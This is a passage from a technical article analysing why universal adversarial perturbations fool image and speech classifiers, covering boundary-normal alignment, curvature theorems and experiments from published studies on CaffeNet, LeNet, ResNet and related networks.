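u = ±(ε/α)v

has a fooling rate of at least the attack's own fooling rate minus (1 − λ)/(1 − α²).

The subtracted term comes from the inequality of Dohmatob and colleagues with k = 1 and s_k = λ. If the component of ν along v has size at least α, then scaling v to length ε/α gives it a component of at least ε along ν. That component is at least as long as A(x), so the perturbation crosses the boundary.

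The proof gives a universal direction, but not a single perturbation that an attacker could add to every image, because the sign depends on the input. An input counts as well-aligned if |ν·v| ≥ α, so ν·v can be positive or negative. Adding (ε/α)v changes the label if ν·v is positive, but the attacker has to subtract it if ν·v is negative.

A two-class linear classifier with balanced classes shows that this gap is real. Every ν is plus or minus the same vector, so λ = 1 and the subtracted term is zero. If the attack fools the classifier on every input, the theorem appears to imply a fooling rate of 100%, but no single vector can fool such a classifier on more than half of the inputs.

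There are two ways to get a guarantee for a single signed perturbation. The first is to halve the bound. Each well-aligned input responds to at least one of the two signs, so the better sign works on at least half of them. The linear example shows that no larger fraction is guaranteed.

The second uses the average direction m, which retains the signs that the singular values discard. Let v be m divided by its length. The average of ν·v is then ‖m‖, and no single value can exceed 1. It follows that the share of inputs with ν·v ≥ α is at least

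(‖m‖ − α)/(1 − α).

If ‖m‖ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, at least 60% of the inputs are well-aligned with the same sign. For the balanced linear classifier, ‖m‖ = 0, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

Even with the sign chosen for each input, the theorem gives a strong guarantee only when the first direction is very dominant. Starting from an attack that always succeeds, λ must be at least 0.85 to guarantee a fooling rate of 80% with α = 0.5. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the guaranteed rate is only 12%. Kamath and colleagues do not report λ for their networks. If the axis of the CaffeNet plot shows the whole curve and the curve covers 50,000 photographs, λ for CaffeNet is at most 25/50,000, or 0.0005. Then α would have to be below 0.022 for the guaranteed rate to be above zero, and the vector would be more than 45 times as long as the longest minimal perturbation.

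Kamath and colleagues add that the proof generalizes easily to the span of the first few singular vectors. The generalization holds only for an attacker who can choose a different vector in that span for each input. For one fixed vector, the √m from the flat-boundary theorem reappears.

The length of u also depends on the longest perturbation in the population, so one input far from any boundary can make u very long. Setting ε to the 95th percentile of the perturbation lengths avoids this and lowers the guaranteed fooling rate by at most five percentage points.

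### Testing the flat model on CaffeNet

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran experiments on CaffeNet that provide a numerical test of the flat model. Random vectors of length 2,000 changed 38% of labels when drawn from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, and 10% when drawn from the whole input space.

In the simplest version of the model, every photograph has a single flat boundary at a distance of 52. If the normals lie entirely in the 100-dimensional subspace, the component of a random vector along a normal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200, the typical component calculated earlier. The vector changes the label if this component is above 52, or 0.26 standard deviations, which happens 40% of the time. If only half of each normal's length lies in the subspace, the standard deviation is 100 and the label changes 30% of the time.

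Both predictions are close to 38%, but this is a weak test of containment because removing half the length of every normal (three quarters of its energy) changes the prediction by only ten percentage points. The vectors are so long compared with the margin that their sign matters more than their exact alignment.

The same model fails for noise drawn from the whole input space. The boundary is ten standard deviations away, so the predicted fooling rate is less than one in 10^20. Adding boundaries with the other 998 classes at the same distance would raise that rate at most about a thousandfold, which is still negligible.

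#### What unequal margins could explain

Some photographs are presumably much closer to a boundary than others, and these could account for the 10%. In the flat model, a random vector changes a given photograph's label at most half the time, because the vector and its negative are equally likely and only one of them can cross the boundary. Photographs with margins above 10 are at least about two standard deviations from the boundary, so noise changes at most 2.3% of their labels. For noise to change 10% of all labels, at least 16% of photographs must have margins below about 10, a fifth of the typical margin. This seems plausible for a network that chooses among 1,000 classes, many of which look alike.

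Unequal margins also change what we can infer about the normals from the 38%. Suppose the margins follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones are rare. A mean margin of about 17 reproduces the 10% for noise. With that mean, each normal needs only about 7% of its energy in the 100-dimensional subspace to reproduce the 38%, compared with about 70% if every margin were 52.

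The same two fooling rates are therefore compatible with normals that lie mostly inside the subspace or mostly outside it. Even 7% would be about a hundred times what a random 100-dimensional subspace captures, so the subspace would still be unusually sensitive. But it would not contain most of the normals, contrary to what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested from the singular values.

Unequal margins can't fully explain why noise of length 20,000 changes most labels. If each photograph had only one flat boundary, noise of any length could change at most half the labels. At length 20,000, this flat model predicts a fooling rate of 16% for equal margins of 52 and about 38% for the exponential margins. Photographs must therefore have boundaries on other sides, boundaries that bend towards them, or both. The figure of 52 is a rough conversion from the observed effect of noise, not a measured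 margin.

#### What the optimised perturbation requires

The optimised universal perturbation changed about 85% of labels at the same length of 2,000. In the flat model, if every margin is 52, its unit direction needs a component of only 52/2,000 = 0.026 along the normal of each boundary it crosses. This corresponds to an angle of 88.5 degrees from the normal, so the perturbation can be almost parallel to every boundary as long as it tilts slightly toward each one.

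The average squared component along the perturbation's direction must then be at least 0.85 × 0.026², or 0.00057. No direction captures more energy than the first singular vector, so for 50,000 photographs the first singular value, σ_1, must be at least 5.4, just above the top of the published plot's axis. With the exponential margins, the minimum falls to about 1.5, no higher than random directions would give. Telling these cases apart requires the margins as well as the published curve.

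A direct test would need three numbers for each photograph: its margin, the component of the perturbation along its normal, and the length at which the perturbation first changes its label. If the nearest boundary is flat and the perturbation crosses it first, that length equals the margin divided by the component. If the label changes at a shorter length, either the boundary bends towards the photograph or the perturbation crosses another boundary first.

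## Are normals enough, or does the curvature of the boundary matter?

A deep network's normals usually span more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat-boundary theorem guarantees only a vector much longer than the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found. In 2017, they argued that the boundary's curvature helps explain why shorter perturbations work. They proved a theorem for curved boundaries and tested its main prediction on a small network.

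### Principal curvature

At the boundary point z nearest to an input x, the boundary has a curvature in each tangent direction t. The plane through z containing t and the normal cuts the boundary along a curve, and the curvature has size 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits this curve at z. The curvature is positive if the curve bends towards x and negative if it bends away.

Suppose x has label i and the class across the boundary is j. Let G = f_j − f_i, which rises from a negative value at x to zero at z, and let H be the Hessian of G at z, the matrix of its second derivatives. For a tangent direction t of length 1, the curvature is

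K(t) = tᵀHt / ‖∇G(z)‖.

A sideways step of length s along t raises G by about ½s²tᵀHt. Moving back towards x by ½K(t)s² cancels that rise, so the boundary has come closer to x by this amount. If the margin is M, a vector perpendicular to the normal reaches the boundary when ½Ks² = M, at a length of

s = √(2M/K).

For M = 1 and K = ½, this length is 2. Moving in this direction would never reach a flat boundary. Because s is squared, −t works as well as t. A shared direction of positive curvature can therefore give a universal perturbation with one fixed sign, whereas shared normals on a flat boundary give only a universal direction.

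The principal directions are tangent directions chosen one at a time, each with the greatest curvature among those perpendicular to the ones already chosen. Their curvatures, called the principal curvatures, are eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇G‖, where P removes the component along the normal. There are d − 1 of them, or 3,071 for a CIFAR-10 image. The matrix's remaining eigenvalue is zero, and its eigenvector is the normal.

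### The curved-boundary theorem

The theorem again sets every margin to 1. It uses a disk in the plane that contains r(x) and a candidate vector v. The disk contains x, and its edge touches the boundary at z. The theorem assumes that every point of the plane outside the disk and within distance ρ of x has a different label from x.

A number κ sets the size of the disk. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the radius as 1/κ, but their formula omits the ½ from the second-order expansion, so the radius is 1/(2κ) and their κ is half the ordinary curvature. This κ can't exceed ½, because if the radius were below 1, some other boundary point would be closer to x than z is.

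Let S be an m-dimensional subspace. Suppose that, for almost every input, a random v in S satisfies the disk condition with probability at least 1 − β. Then there is a single vector of length at most

ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the inputs.

The proof, like the one for flat boundaries, draws v at random from S. Let t now stand for the component of v/ρ along the normal. The point x + v lies outside the disk when

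κρ² + (1 − 2κ)ρt ≥ 1 − κ.

If v is perpendicular to the normal, then t = 0 and a length of 1/√κ is enough, which accounts for the second term of ρ. The first term covers the draws in which v points partly away from the boundary, making t negative. In m dimensions |t| is seldom much larger than 1/√m, and the extra length needed to compensate is at most |t|/κ.

The table gives ρ, measured in margins, for δ = 0.2 and β = 0. The last row gives the flat-boundary theorem's guarantee for the same share of inputs.

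| κ | Radius of the disk | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 78 | 31 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 710 | 246 | 99 |
| Flat boundary | – | 26 | 82 | 261 |

On a positively curved boundary, the guaranteed length falls as the subspace grows, because v only has to avoid pointing away from the boundary, and a larger subspace makes that easier. The length rises with subspace size when the boundary is flat, since v then has to point along the normal, which becomes less likely. In practice a larger subspace will usually include flatter directions, so κ will fall as m rises.

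Fairly gentle curvature is enough to matter. The universal perturbation for CaffeNet had a length of 2,000, or about 38 margins if the typical margin is 52. With m = 100, the theorem guarantees 80% fooling at that length when κ is about 0.008, which corresponds to a disk with a radius of about 63 margins.

The theorem makes no assumption about the normals, but its other assumptions are strong. The disk must enclose the region with x's label out to the full distance ρ, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge is more "global" than curvature at a point. The Hessian condition also applies to every direction in the plane, including the normal, which the principal curvatures don't describe. One inequality in their definition of the model is printed backwards, but the proof uses the correct one.

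### The test on LeNet

The team tested the idea on a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They found the boundary point nearest to each of 100 training images, computed the Hessian at each point, projected it onto the tangent directions, and averaged the 100 matrices. The curvature subspace, S_c, is the span of the first m eigenvectors of this average.

Averaging the Hessians lets positive and negative curvature cancel. If the boundary bends towards half the images along some direction and equally far away from the other half, the average curvature in that direction is zero. The top eigenvectors are therefore directions with positive curvature around many images at once. The average does not divide each Hessian by the length of the gradient, so images where the score difference is steep get more weight than their curvature warrants.

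On 1,000 validation images not used to choose S_c, the average second derivative along random directions in S_c was clearly positive when m was small. This supports the claim that the positive curvature is shared. The experiment can't test the theorem's predicted length, because the plotted quantity is also not divided by the gradient's length and so doesn't give a value of κ.

The main result is that random vectors drawn from S_c changed the labels of nearly 85% of the validation images when m was small. The team had scaled these vectors to a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. The team's original algorithm changes about as many labels but needs at least 2,000 training images, while constructing S_c took 100.

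The 85% alone could arise without curvature. In a linear classifier with ten classes, adding a long enough vector v to every input gives them all the same label, that of the class whose weight vector has the largest inner product with v. If the classes are balanced, this changes the label of 90% of the inputs, even though every boundary is flat.

A more informative comparison, in the same figure, is with random vectors of the same length from S_f, the span of the top singular vectors of the matrix of normals. These fooled fewer images than vectors from S_c, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that the flat model cannot produce fooling rates as high as those of S_c. They give no number for S_f in the text, so the size of the gap can only be read from the plotted curve.

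Part of this gap comes from counting only v, not −v. With one flat boundary per image, a random vector with a fixed sign fools at most half of the images on average. Allowing either sign would have tested the flat model more fairly. Even so, an attacker who wants one fixed pattern does better with S_c, at least for this network.

Cross-sections of the boundary support the same conclusion. For CaffeNet on ImageNet and LeNet on CIFAR-10, the team plotted the boundary in the plane spanned by r(x) and a universal perturbation from their original algorithm. The boundary bent strongly towards the images, although the algorithm was not designed to find curvature. It was nearly flat along random directions.

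### Why the two subspaces differ, and why they overlap

The two subspaces can be perpendicular. For example, let G(z) = z_1 + z_2²/4 − 1, and take inputs with z_1 = z_2 = 0 and any values for the remaining coordinates. The nearest boundary point is one unit away along the first axis, so every normal points along that axis and N has rank 1. All the curvature is along the second axis. Any vector longer than 2 along the second axis, in either direction, moves every input across the boundary, although it is perpendicular to every normal.

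At any single boundary point, the principal directions are perpendicular to the normal. But the normal at one point can have a component along a principal direction at another, because curvature is the rate at which the normal turns along the boundary. In the example, the normal at the boundary point with z_2 = 1 is proportional to (1, ½), which is about 27 degrees from the first axis towards the second. If the inputs were spread out along the second axis, their normals would have components along it too.

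Measured normals overlap with shared curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions around 100 CIFAR-10 training images and took the 200 leading singular vectors of the combined matrix. Minimal perturbations, which are normal to the boundary, kept 0.64 of their length when projected onto this 200-dimensional subspace for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN (Network-in-Network, another small convolutional network), compared with 0.25 for random vectors. Squaring these figures shows that the subspace holds about 41% and 36% of the normals' energy, against 6% by chance, so more than half of the energy lies outside it.

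Smoothness is unlikely to explain this overlap. The difference between two photographs is smooth in much the same way as the photographs, yet its projection onto the subspace had only about 0.10 of its original length, a smaller fraction than for random noise.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, provide some evidence that the two subspaces are closer than the LeNet comparison suggests. For several convolutional networks, they averaged the Hessians for each class and projected images onto the most curved directions. A fairly small number of these directions often preserved most of the networks' accuracy. When they replaced the curved directions with singular vectors of stacked DeepFool perturbations, accuracy rose with the number of directions in much the same way.

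This shows that both subspaces contain the information needed for classification, but showing that they coincide would require measuring the principal angles between them. In the same tests, directions of negative curvature preserved accuracy about as well as directions of positive curvature. Only positive curvature helps a universal perturbation, so accuracy cannot be used to distinguish the cases that matter for the theorem.

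Jetley and colleagues also tested the prediction about signs more directly, by shifting whole sets of images along the most positively curved direction for a chosen class. As the shift grew, the network assigned more of the images to that class, whether the shift was positive or negative. A flat boundary between two classes would have produced this effect for only one sign.

### The boundary around a single image

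Paiton and colleagues studied the boundary around one image at a time, with newer and larger networks. They searched for 50 perpendicular directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, taking the shortest perturbation first and then repeatedly the shortest one perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Each direction is the best the search found given the earlier ones, so the measured distances are upper limits on the distance to the boundary.

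The search reached 50 directions for every image. In a linear classifier with ten classes, it would have stopped after at most nine, because any other direction would run parallel to all the boundaries. Most of the 50 directions must therefore exist because the boundaries are not flat.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after perturbations of a given length along the first and the tenth direction. Its accuracy without perturbations was 95.3% after standard training and 90.8% after adversarial training.

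| Length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

For the standard network, the typical margin is a little over 0.1, and for most images the boundary is less than 0.25 away even along the tenth direction. Adversarial training makes both distances several times larger.

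The team also searched between these directions by drawing 100 random directions in subspaces of up to 50 dimensions around each image and measuring the distance to the boundary along each. The average distance grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. They conclude that the boundary is close to an image throughout a large, continuous region, not just in a few isolated directions.

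The distances are probably somewhat too small, because the team kept only boundary points with valid pixel values. A longer step is more likely to push a pixel out of range, so the discarded points would tend to be the more distant ones. At least 40% of the sampled directions gave valid points for the standard network, and at least 60% did for the adversarially trained one.

#### Curvature from the shape operator

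Paiton and colleagues measured curvature with the shape operator, a matrix that describes how fast the normal turns as one moves in any tangent direction, and whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. The researchers computed it at boundary points along ten directions around each of 50 images, then restricted it to chosen subspaces.

Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. For the standard network, the mean curvature tended to be negative, both over the whole input space and within the subspaces where the boundary is close. Curvature was much more extreme in those subspaces than in random ones. This agrees with the nearly flat boundaries in random cross-sections of LeNet and CaffeNet. Boundary points near an image were also more curved than those on the path from one test image to another.

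Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially in the subspaces where the boundary is close. A much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave similar curvature profiles, but this check covered only ten images and eight directions around each. Across all the comparisons, the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture did.

#### Corrections to earlier formulas

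Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, and they test them on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature is 1/r. One formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis, uses the projection P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which removes the normal component only if the gradient has length 1. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, the true curvature is 0.1, and the formula's average error was about 150,000.

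The other formula, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, divides by the squared length of the gradient, so it does give a projection. Its average error was 1/(nr) in n dimensions in every test, exactly as expected if the n − 1 true curvatures are correct and the test also counts the zero eigenvalue along the normal. Without that eigenvalue, the formula agrees with the one Paiton and colleagues derive. For CIFAR-10, counting the zero eigenvalue would change the mean curvature by only one part in 3,072.

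If the team's code followed the formula as printed in the thesis, an error in the projection could have distorted the curvature values in the 2017 work, and perhaps the choice of S_c. The 85% fooling rate comes from counting changed labels, so the error could not have produced it.

Paiton and colleagues also correct earlier work on the number of adversarial dimensions around an image. Some studies built perpendicular vectors and then clipped the perturbed pixels to the valid range, which changes the vectors' directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated one such procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of vectors was still perpendicular.

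### Does negative mean curvature contradict shared positive curvature?

The two findings can both hold. On average, a standard network's decision boundary bends away from nearby images, whereas the theorem requires it to bend towards them. The average covers thousands of directions, so the boundary can bend away on average and still bend strongly towards the image in a few dozen directions.

Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the boundary near every image has 30 principal curvatures of +5, 100 of −5 and 2,941 of zero. The mean curvature is then −0.11, but a vector along any of the 30 positive directions still reaches the boundary at a length of √(2 × 0.1/5) = 0.2, only twice the margin.

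The choice of boundary point also biases the mean towards negative values. Paiton and colleagues note that, at the point nearest the image, the boundary can bend towards the image only if its radius of curvature exceeds the distance between them. With a margin of 0.1, the principal curvatures there cannot exceed 10 but can be arbitrarily negative, so a few strongly negative ones can outweigh many positive ones.

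Fawzi and colleagues saw both patterns in the same networks in 2017. The mean curvature was negative near 97% of natural images for LeNet and 94% for NiN. These signs follow the paper's text, because the row labels in its table have them reversed. They also found that the directions in which the boundary curved most near 100 training images were unusually curved near 1,000 unseen ones. They measured only the magnitude of this shared curvature, so the evidence that it is positive comes from the LeNet test of S_c.

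The mean curvature at each image doesn't show whether different images share their positive directions, because it is the same either way. If the 30 positive directions in the invented example were the same for every image, any vector of length 0.2 in their span would be a universal perturbation, as long as it was perpendicular to the normals. If each image instead had its own 30 directions, unrelated to those of other images, the averaged Hessian would have a curvature of about −0.11 in every direction, and no universal perturbation would arise from curvature.

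The 50 directions that Paiton and colleagues found around each image have the same ambiguity. The team points out that these directions differ from a subspace of directions that transfer between images.

One could test whether the images share weak directions using the data Paiton and colleagues already have. Let Q_x be the matrix that projects onto the 50-dimensional subspace around image x, and average Q_x over the 100 images. An eigenvalue of 1 would mean that some direction lies in all 100 subspaces. The eigenvalues average 50/3,072, or 0.016, and if the subspaces were unrelated, nearly all would be below about 0.05. This is the normal-matrix analysis with 50 columns per image instead of one, so it would also detect weak directions that are not the shortest around any image. Paiton and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so their study leaves open how much the images' weak directions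 have in common.

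## Why would the normals line up at all?

There is no obvious reason for the boundary near a photograph of a dog to face the same way as the boundary near a photograph of a bridge. Researchers have proposed four explanations: the network has few classes, it responds mainly to features that help it classify, natural images are smooth, and the architecture makes some directions easier to learn than others. Most of the experiments date from 2016 to 2021 and use convolutional networks. Observations of an already trained network usually fit several explanations, so the most informative experiments were those in which researchers changed a network's data or design and then retrained it.

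### A small number of classes

A linear classifier's normals line up because they are all differences between a few weight vectors. In a deep network, the gradients of the class scores vary from input to input, so this explanation works only if there is also a reason for the gradients to agree across inputs.

The main evidence that a few labels dominate comes from universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of GoogLeNet's labels, with an arrow from class i to class j if a universal perturbation moved most images of class i to class j. The graph fell into separate groups, and within each group most arrows pointed to the same label. The algorithm that computes the perturbations wasn't given these dominant labels as targets. They could help to line up the normals if they are also on the far side of many images' nearest boundaries.

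The team suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this idea on a convolutional network that sorts short recordings into 12 classes, including "left", "stop" and "silence". The network labelled a million random inputs "silence", though "silence" was never a dominant class. But random noise is a poor guide to the regions near real speech, so this result rules out only the simplest version of the idea.

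They then computed ten universal perturbations. In nine of them, most of the fooled recordings were classified as "left" or "unknown". When they excluded "left" as a target, "unknown" dominated in nine cases out of ten. When they excluded both, "up" usually dominated. The average fooling rate fell only from 37.9% to 33.8%, so the attack doesn't depend on any particular class.

#### An exception to the fast decline

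Vadillo and colleagues also computed the singular values of DeepFool perturbations for this network. With each recording represented as a list of 16,000 numbers, the singular values fell about as slowly as those of random vectors, whereas other teams measured a fast decline on images. Having only 12 classes was therefore not enough to line up this network's normals. Inaccurate DeepFool directions could have hidden some structure, though, and the team doesn't report checking their accuracy.

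A likely reason the normals of raw recordings have little in common is that the network first converts each recording into a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency over time but not the positions of the waves' peaks. To strengthen a frequency efficiently, a perturbation has to match its peaks to those already in the recording, and these fall in different places in different recordings. The network could therefore be sensitive to the same change in every spectrogram, but the most efficient perturbation for producing that change would differ between recordings.

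When the team expressed the perturbations as changes in the network's compressed version of the spectrogram, the singular values fell quickly, but they also fell quickly for random noise added to the recordings. The conversion itself can therefore produce a fast decline.

The subspaces still differed in how often they fooled the network. The team drew random vectors of length 100 from the span of up to 100 leading singular vectors. These fooled the network on about 48% of recordings when the singular vectors came from DeepFool perturbations, and on 17% when they came from random noise. Of the first 50 DeepFool singular vectors, 62% changed the network's answer to "left" or "unknown" in more than 80% of the cases where they fooled it. The most effective shared directions therefore lead mainly to the dominant classes.

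Finally, the team searched for short patterns that the network would confidently label "left" when given nothing else. Adding these patterns to recordings fooled the network 32.6% of the time, almost as often as the universal perturbations did. Patterns for "unknown" fooled it 30.3% of the time on average, and those for the other ten classes did so between 16.9% and 25.5% of the time. The team concluded that a class becomes dominant when the network is especially sensitive to its features.

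### Features that help classification

Jetley and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify images. They moved many images along one such direction and plotted a class score against the distance moved. The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height.

This similarity suggests a way for the gradients of unrelated images to line up. Let a be an image's component along the direction. If the curves differ only in height, the class score has the form

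G(a) + H(rest of the image).

The slope of the score along the direction is then G′(a), which doesn't depend on the rest of the image. Images of a dog and a bridge with the same value of a would have the same gradient component along this direction. The curves were roughly symmetric, so the component can have opposite signs for different images. This doesn't affect the singular values.

To test the link to accuracy, the team shrank ImageNet photographs and enlarged them again before giving them to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. This removes fine detail, and with it many of the directions an attacker could use.

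| Width after shrinking (pixels) | Accuracy | Fooling rate, original DeepFool perturbations | Fooling rate, perturbations ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 88.3% |

Shrinking seems to protect the network at first, but longer perturbations restore most of the fooling rate. At a width of 100 pixels, these perturbations were only about 1.5% as long as the average image. Removing directions therefore reduced accuracy, but the network remained vulnerable.

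All of this describes a network after training, so it can't show why the network came to rely on these directions. A reviewer of the paper by Jetley and colleagues similarly objected that it had not addressed the "why" question even at the level of intuition.

#### Changing the useful features

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, took the more direct approach of changing the features and retraining. They first trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers on an artificial 100-dimensional data set, in which one direction separated two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 within the 99 noise dimensions.

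If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along a given direction is inversely proportional to the length of the normal's projection onto that direction. The useful direction therefore captures about 96% of the normals' energy, compared with 1% for a random direction. In this case, the normals line up because only one direction helps the network classify.

The useful directions in photographs are harder to identify, so the team moved them. They split each image into wave patterns, from smooth, low-frequency ones to fine, high-frequency ones. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a LeNet trained on MNIST, the boundary was close to the images along low frequencies and far away along high ones. The team then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. For these networks, the boundary was close along high frequencies, although the new pattern wasn't an exact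 mirror image of the old one. The data therefore strongly influences which directions are weak.

In another test, the team removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10. A DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, had boundaries at fairly similar distances across all frequencies when trained on the original images. After training on the filtered images, its boundaries were far away along the high frequencies. The network trained on the original images depended on high-frequency features, and classified only 27.5% of the filtered images correctly. Yet it barely needed those features, since the network trained without them still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, only about three percentage points fewer than the network trained on the original images.

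A network may ignore a useful feature. In another artificial data set, a flat boundary could separate the classes along one direction, and alternating stripes could separate them along another. When the gap between the classes along the first direction was small, the network used the stripes and was almost insensitive to the first direction. Once the gap passed a certain size, the network switched abruptly to the flat boundary. It classified the test data perfectly before and after the switch, so accuracy alone can't explain which feature it learned.

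### The smoothness of images

Most of the information that identifies a photograph's content is in its low frequencies. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, reasoned that convolutional networks might therefore respond especially strongly to low-frequency patterns. They compared random noise from the whole input space with random noise from the lowest eighth of frequencies in each direction, a subspace with 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions. The low-frequency noise fooled a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs much more often than ordinary noise of the same length.

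They also restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack to this subspace. It still succeeded on every image, and the average squared length of its perturbations was only 2.5 times as large as without the restriction. If the boundaries are flat, the subspace must hold about 1/2.5, or 40%, of the normals' energy. A random subspace of the same size would hold 1.6%. With a 588-dimensional subspace, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of images, and the same calculation gives about 17%, compared with 0.4% by chance.

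These estimates are rough because the Carlini–Wagner attack often doesn't find the shortest perturbation. But Guo and colleagues chose the subspaces without using the network's normals, so a general sensitivity to smooth patterns could explain much of the fast decline in the singular values.

A smaller search space could also make an attack easier, whatever frequencies that space contains. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by controlling which frequencies an attack could use. The attacks improved only when they kept the low frequencies, so reducing the number of dimensions was not enough by itself.

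Smoothness doesn't explain why the boundary was also close along high frequencies on CIFAR-10, or why different photographs would share particular patterns among the thousands of possible smooth ones.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, used input gradients to measure how sensitive networks are to different frequencies. They found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the data set, the training method and the architecture. Frequency sensitivity therefore seems to be more a result of these three factors than a separate cause of the alignment.

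### The architecture

In *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied which directions an architecture can learn easily. They built many two-class data sets of small images. In each data set, a single wave pattern separated the classes and the rest was noise. Most of the convolutional networks they trained fitted the training examples almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new examples depended heavily on the wave's frequency and was lower than that of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

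A pooling layer shrinks an image by combining neighbouring values, for example by averaging them. Removing the pooling layers while keeping the data fixed made accuracy similar across frequencies, which is good evidence that pooling causes much of the difference in accuracy.

#### How pooling makes some directions easier

Suppose a pooling layer averages each pair of neighbouring values in a one-dimensional signal and keeps one result per pair. A wave at three quarters of the maximum frequency then comes out at the same frequency as a wave at one quarter of the maximum. The averaging leaves 15% of the higher-frequency wave's energy and 85% of the lower-frequency wave's.

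Pooling weakens the fine wave more than the coarse one. It therefore weakens the noise more than the signal when the coarse wave carries the class information and the noise is in the fine wave. When the fine wave carries the information, pooling weakens the signal more than the noise and mixes the two. The team proved a formula for the best accuracy any classifier could achieve after pooling. At the noise level of their main experiment, it gives 79% for the coarse wave and 55% for the fine one. Without pooling, perfect accuracy is possible in both cases, because the noise has no component along the useful wave.

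Pooling can also make a direction harder to learn without destroying any information, because it slows training along directions that it weakens.

#### Ranking the directions before training

The team used the term "neural anisotropy directions" for the directions that an architecture learns most easily. To estimate them, they gave the network random weights, computed the gradient g of its output at an input, and averaged the matrix ggᵀ over many draws of the weights. The leading directions are the eigenvectors of the averaged matrix with the largest eigenvalues.

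This closely resembles the analysis of the normal matrix, but averages over random networks instead of inputs. A large eigenvalue therefore shows that networks with this architecture tend to be sensitive along the corresponding direction, not that the normals of one trained network agree across images.

*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) derives similar directions by approximating the network as linear in its weights, but cautions that these directions may not describe what deep networks learn.

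The leading directions aren't always the smoothest ones. For ResNet-18, they combine many separate frequencies, which look like the teeth of a comb when plotted. Comparing how much of the normals' energy the leading directions and the smoothest directions each capture can therefore distinguish the effect of architecture from a general sensitivity to low frequencies.

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that these directions affect what networks learn from photographs. In one, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rotated the data so that the content along the leading directions moved to the last ones, and vice versa. The rotation loses no information, and the networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on test images rotated the same way was much lower.

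In the other experiment, the team added a faint pattern to every training image that revealed the image's class, then tested the network on images without the pattern. When the pattern lay along the leading directions, a ResNet-18 did very badly because it had learned the pattern instead of the photographs' own features. The network classified the test images almost normally when the pattern lay along the last directions. A fully predictive feature of the same size could therefore dominate training or have almost no effect, depending on its direction.

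*A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) also reports that the architecture affects which features a network uses. In its experiments, more than one feature could separate the classes. A fully connected network always used the feature that let a flat boundary separate them, but a ResNet-18 did not.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues left transformers for future work. A standard vision transformer divides an image into patches and has no series of pooling layers, so if its normals do line up, pooling cannot explain why.

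### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations are largely compatible. The labels determine which features are useful, the images determine where those features lie, and the architecture affects which of them the network learns.

Only some of the evidence comes from experiments that changed a possible cause. The frequency swap, the filtered CIFAR-10 images, the rotation and the faint pattern changed the training data, and removing the pooling layers changed the architecture. The label graph, the speech experiments, the shrunken photographs and the low-frequency attacks involved networks that had already finished training.

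In the frequency swap, the weak directions moved with the data while the architecture stayed the same, so the architecture isn't the sole cause. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the data causes the pattern of margins. But the rotation and the faint pattern show that the architecture still affects which features a network learns.

None of these retraining experiments computed the singular values of N. The table shows what each explanation would predict for the normals if it were the only cause.

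| Change before retraining | Few classes | Useful features | Smooth images | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the labels into fewer classes | Fewer dimensions | Fewer dimensions if fewer features are enough | No change | No change |
| Add a faint pattern that reveals the class | No change | Normals turn towards the pattern | No change | No change |
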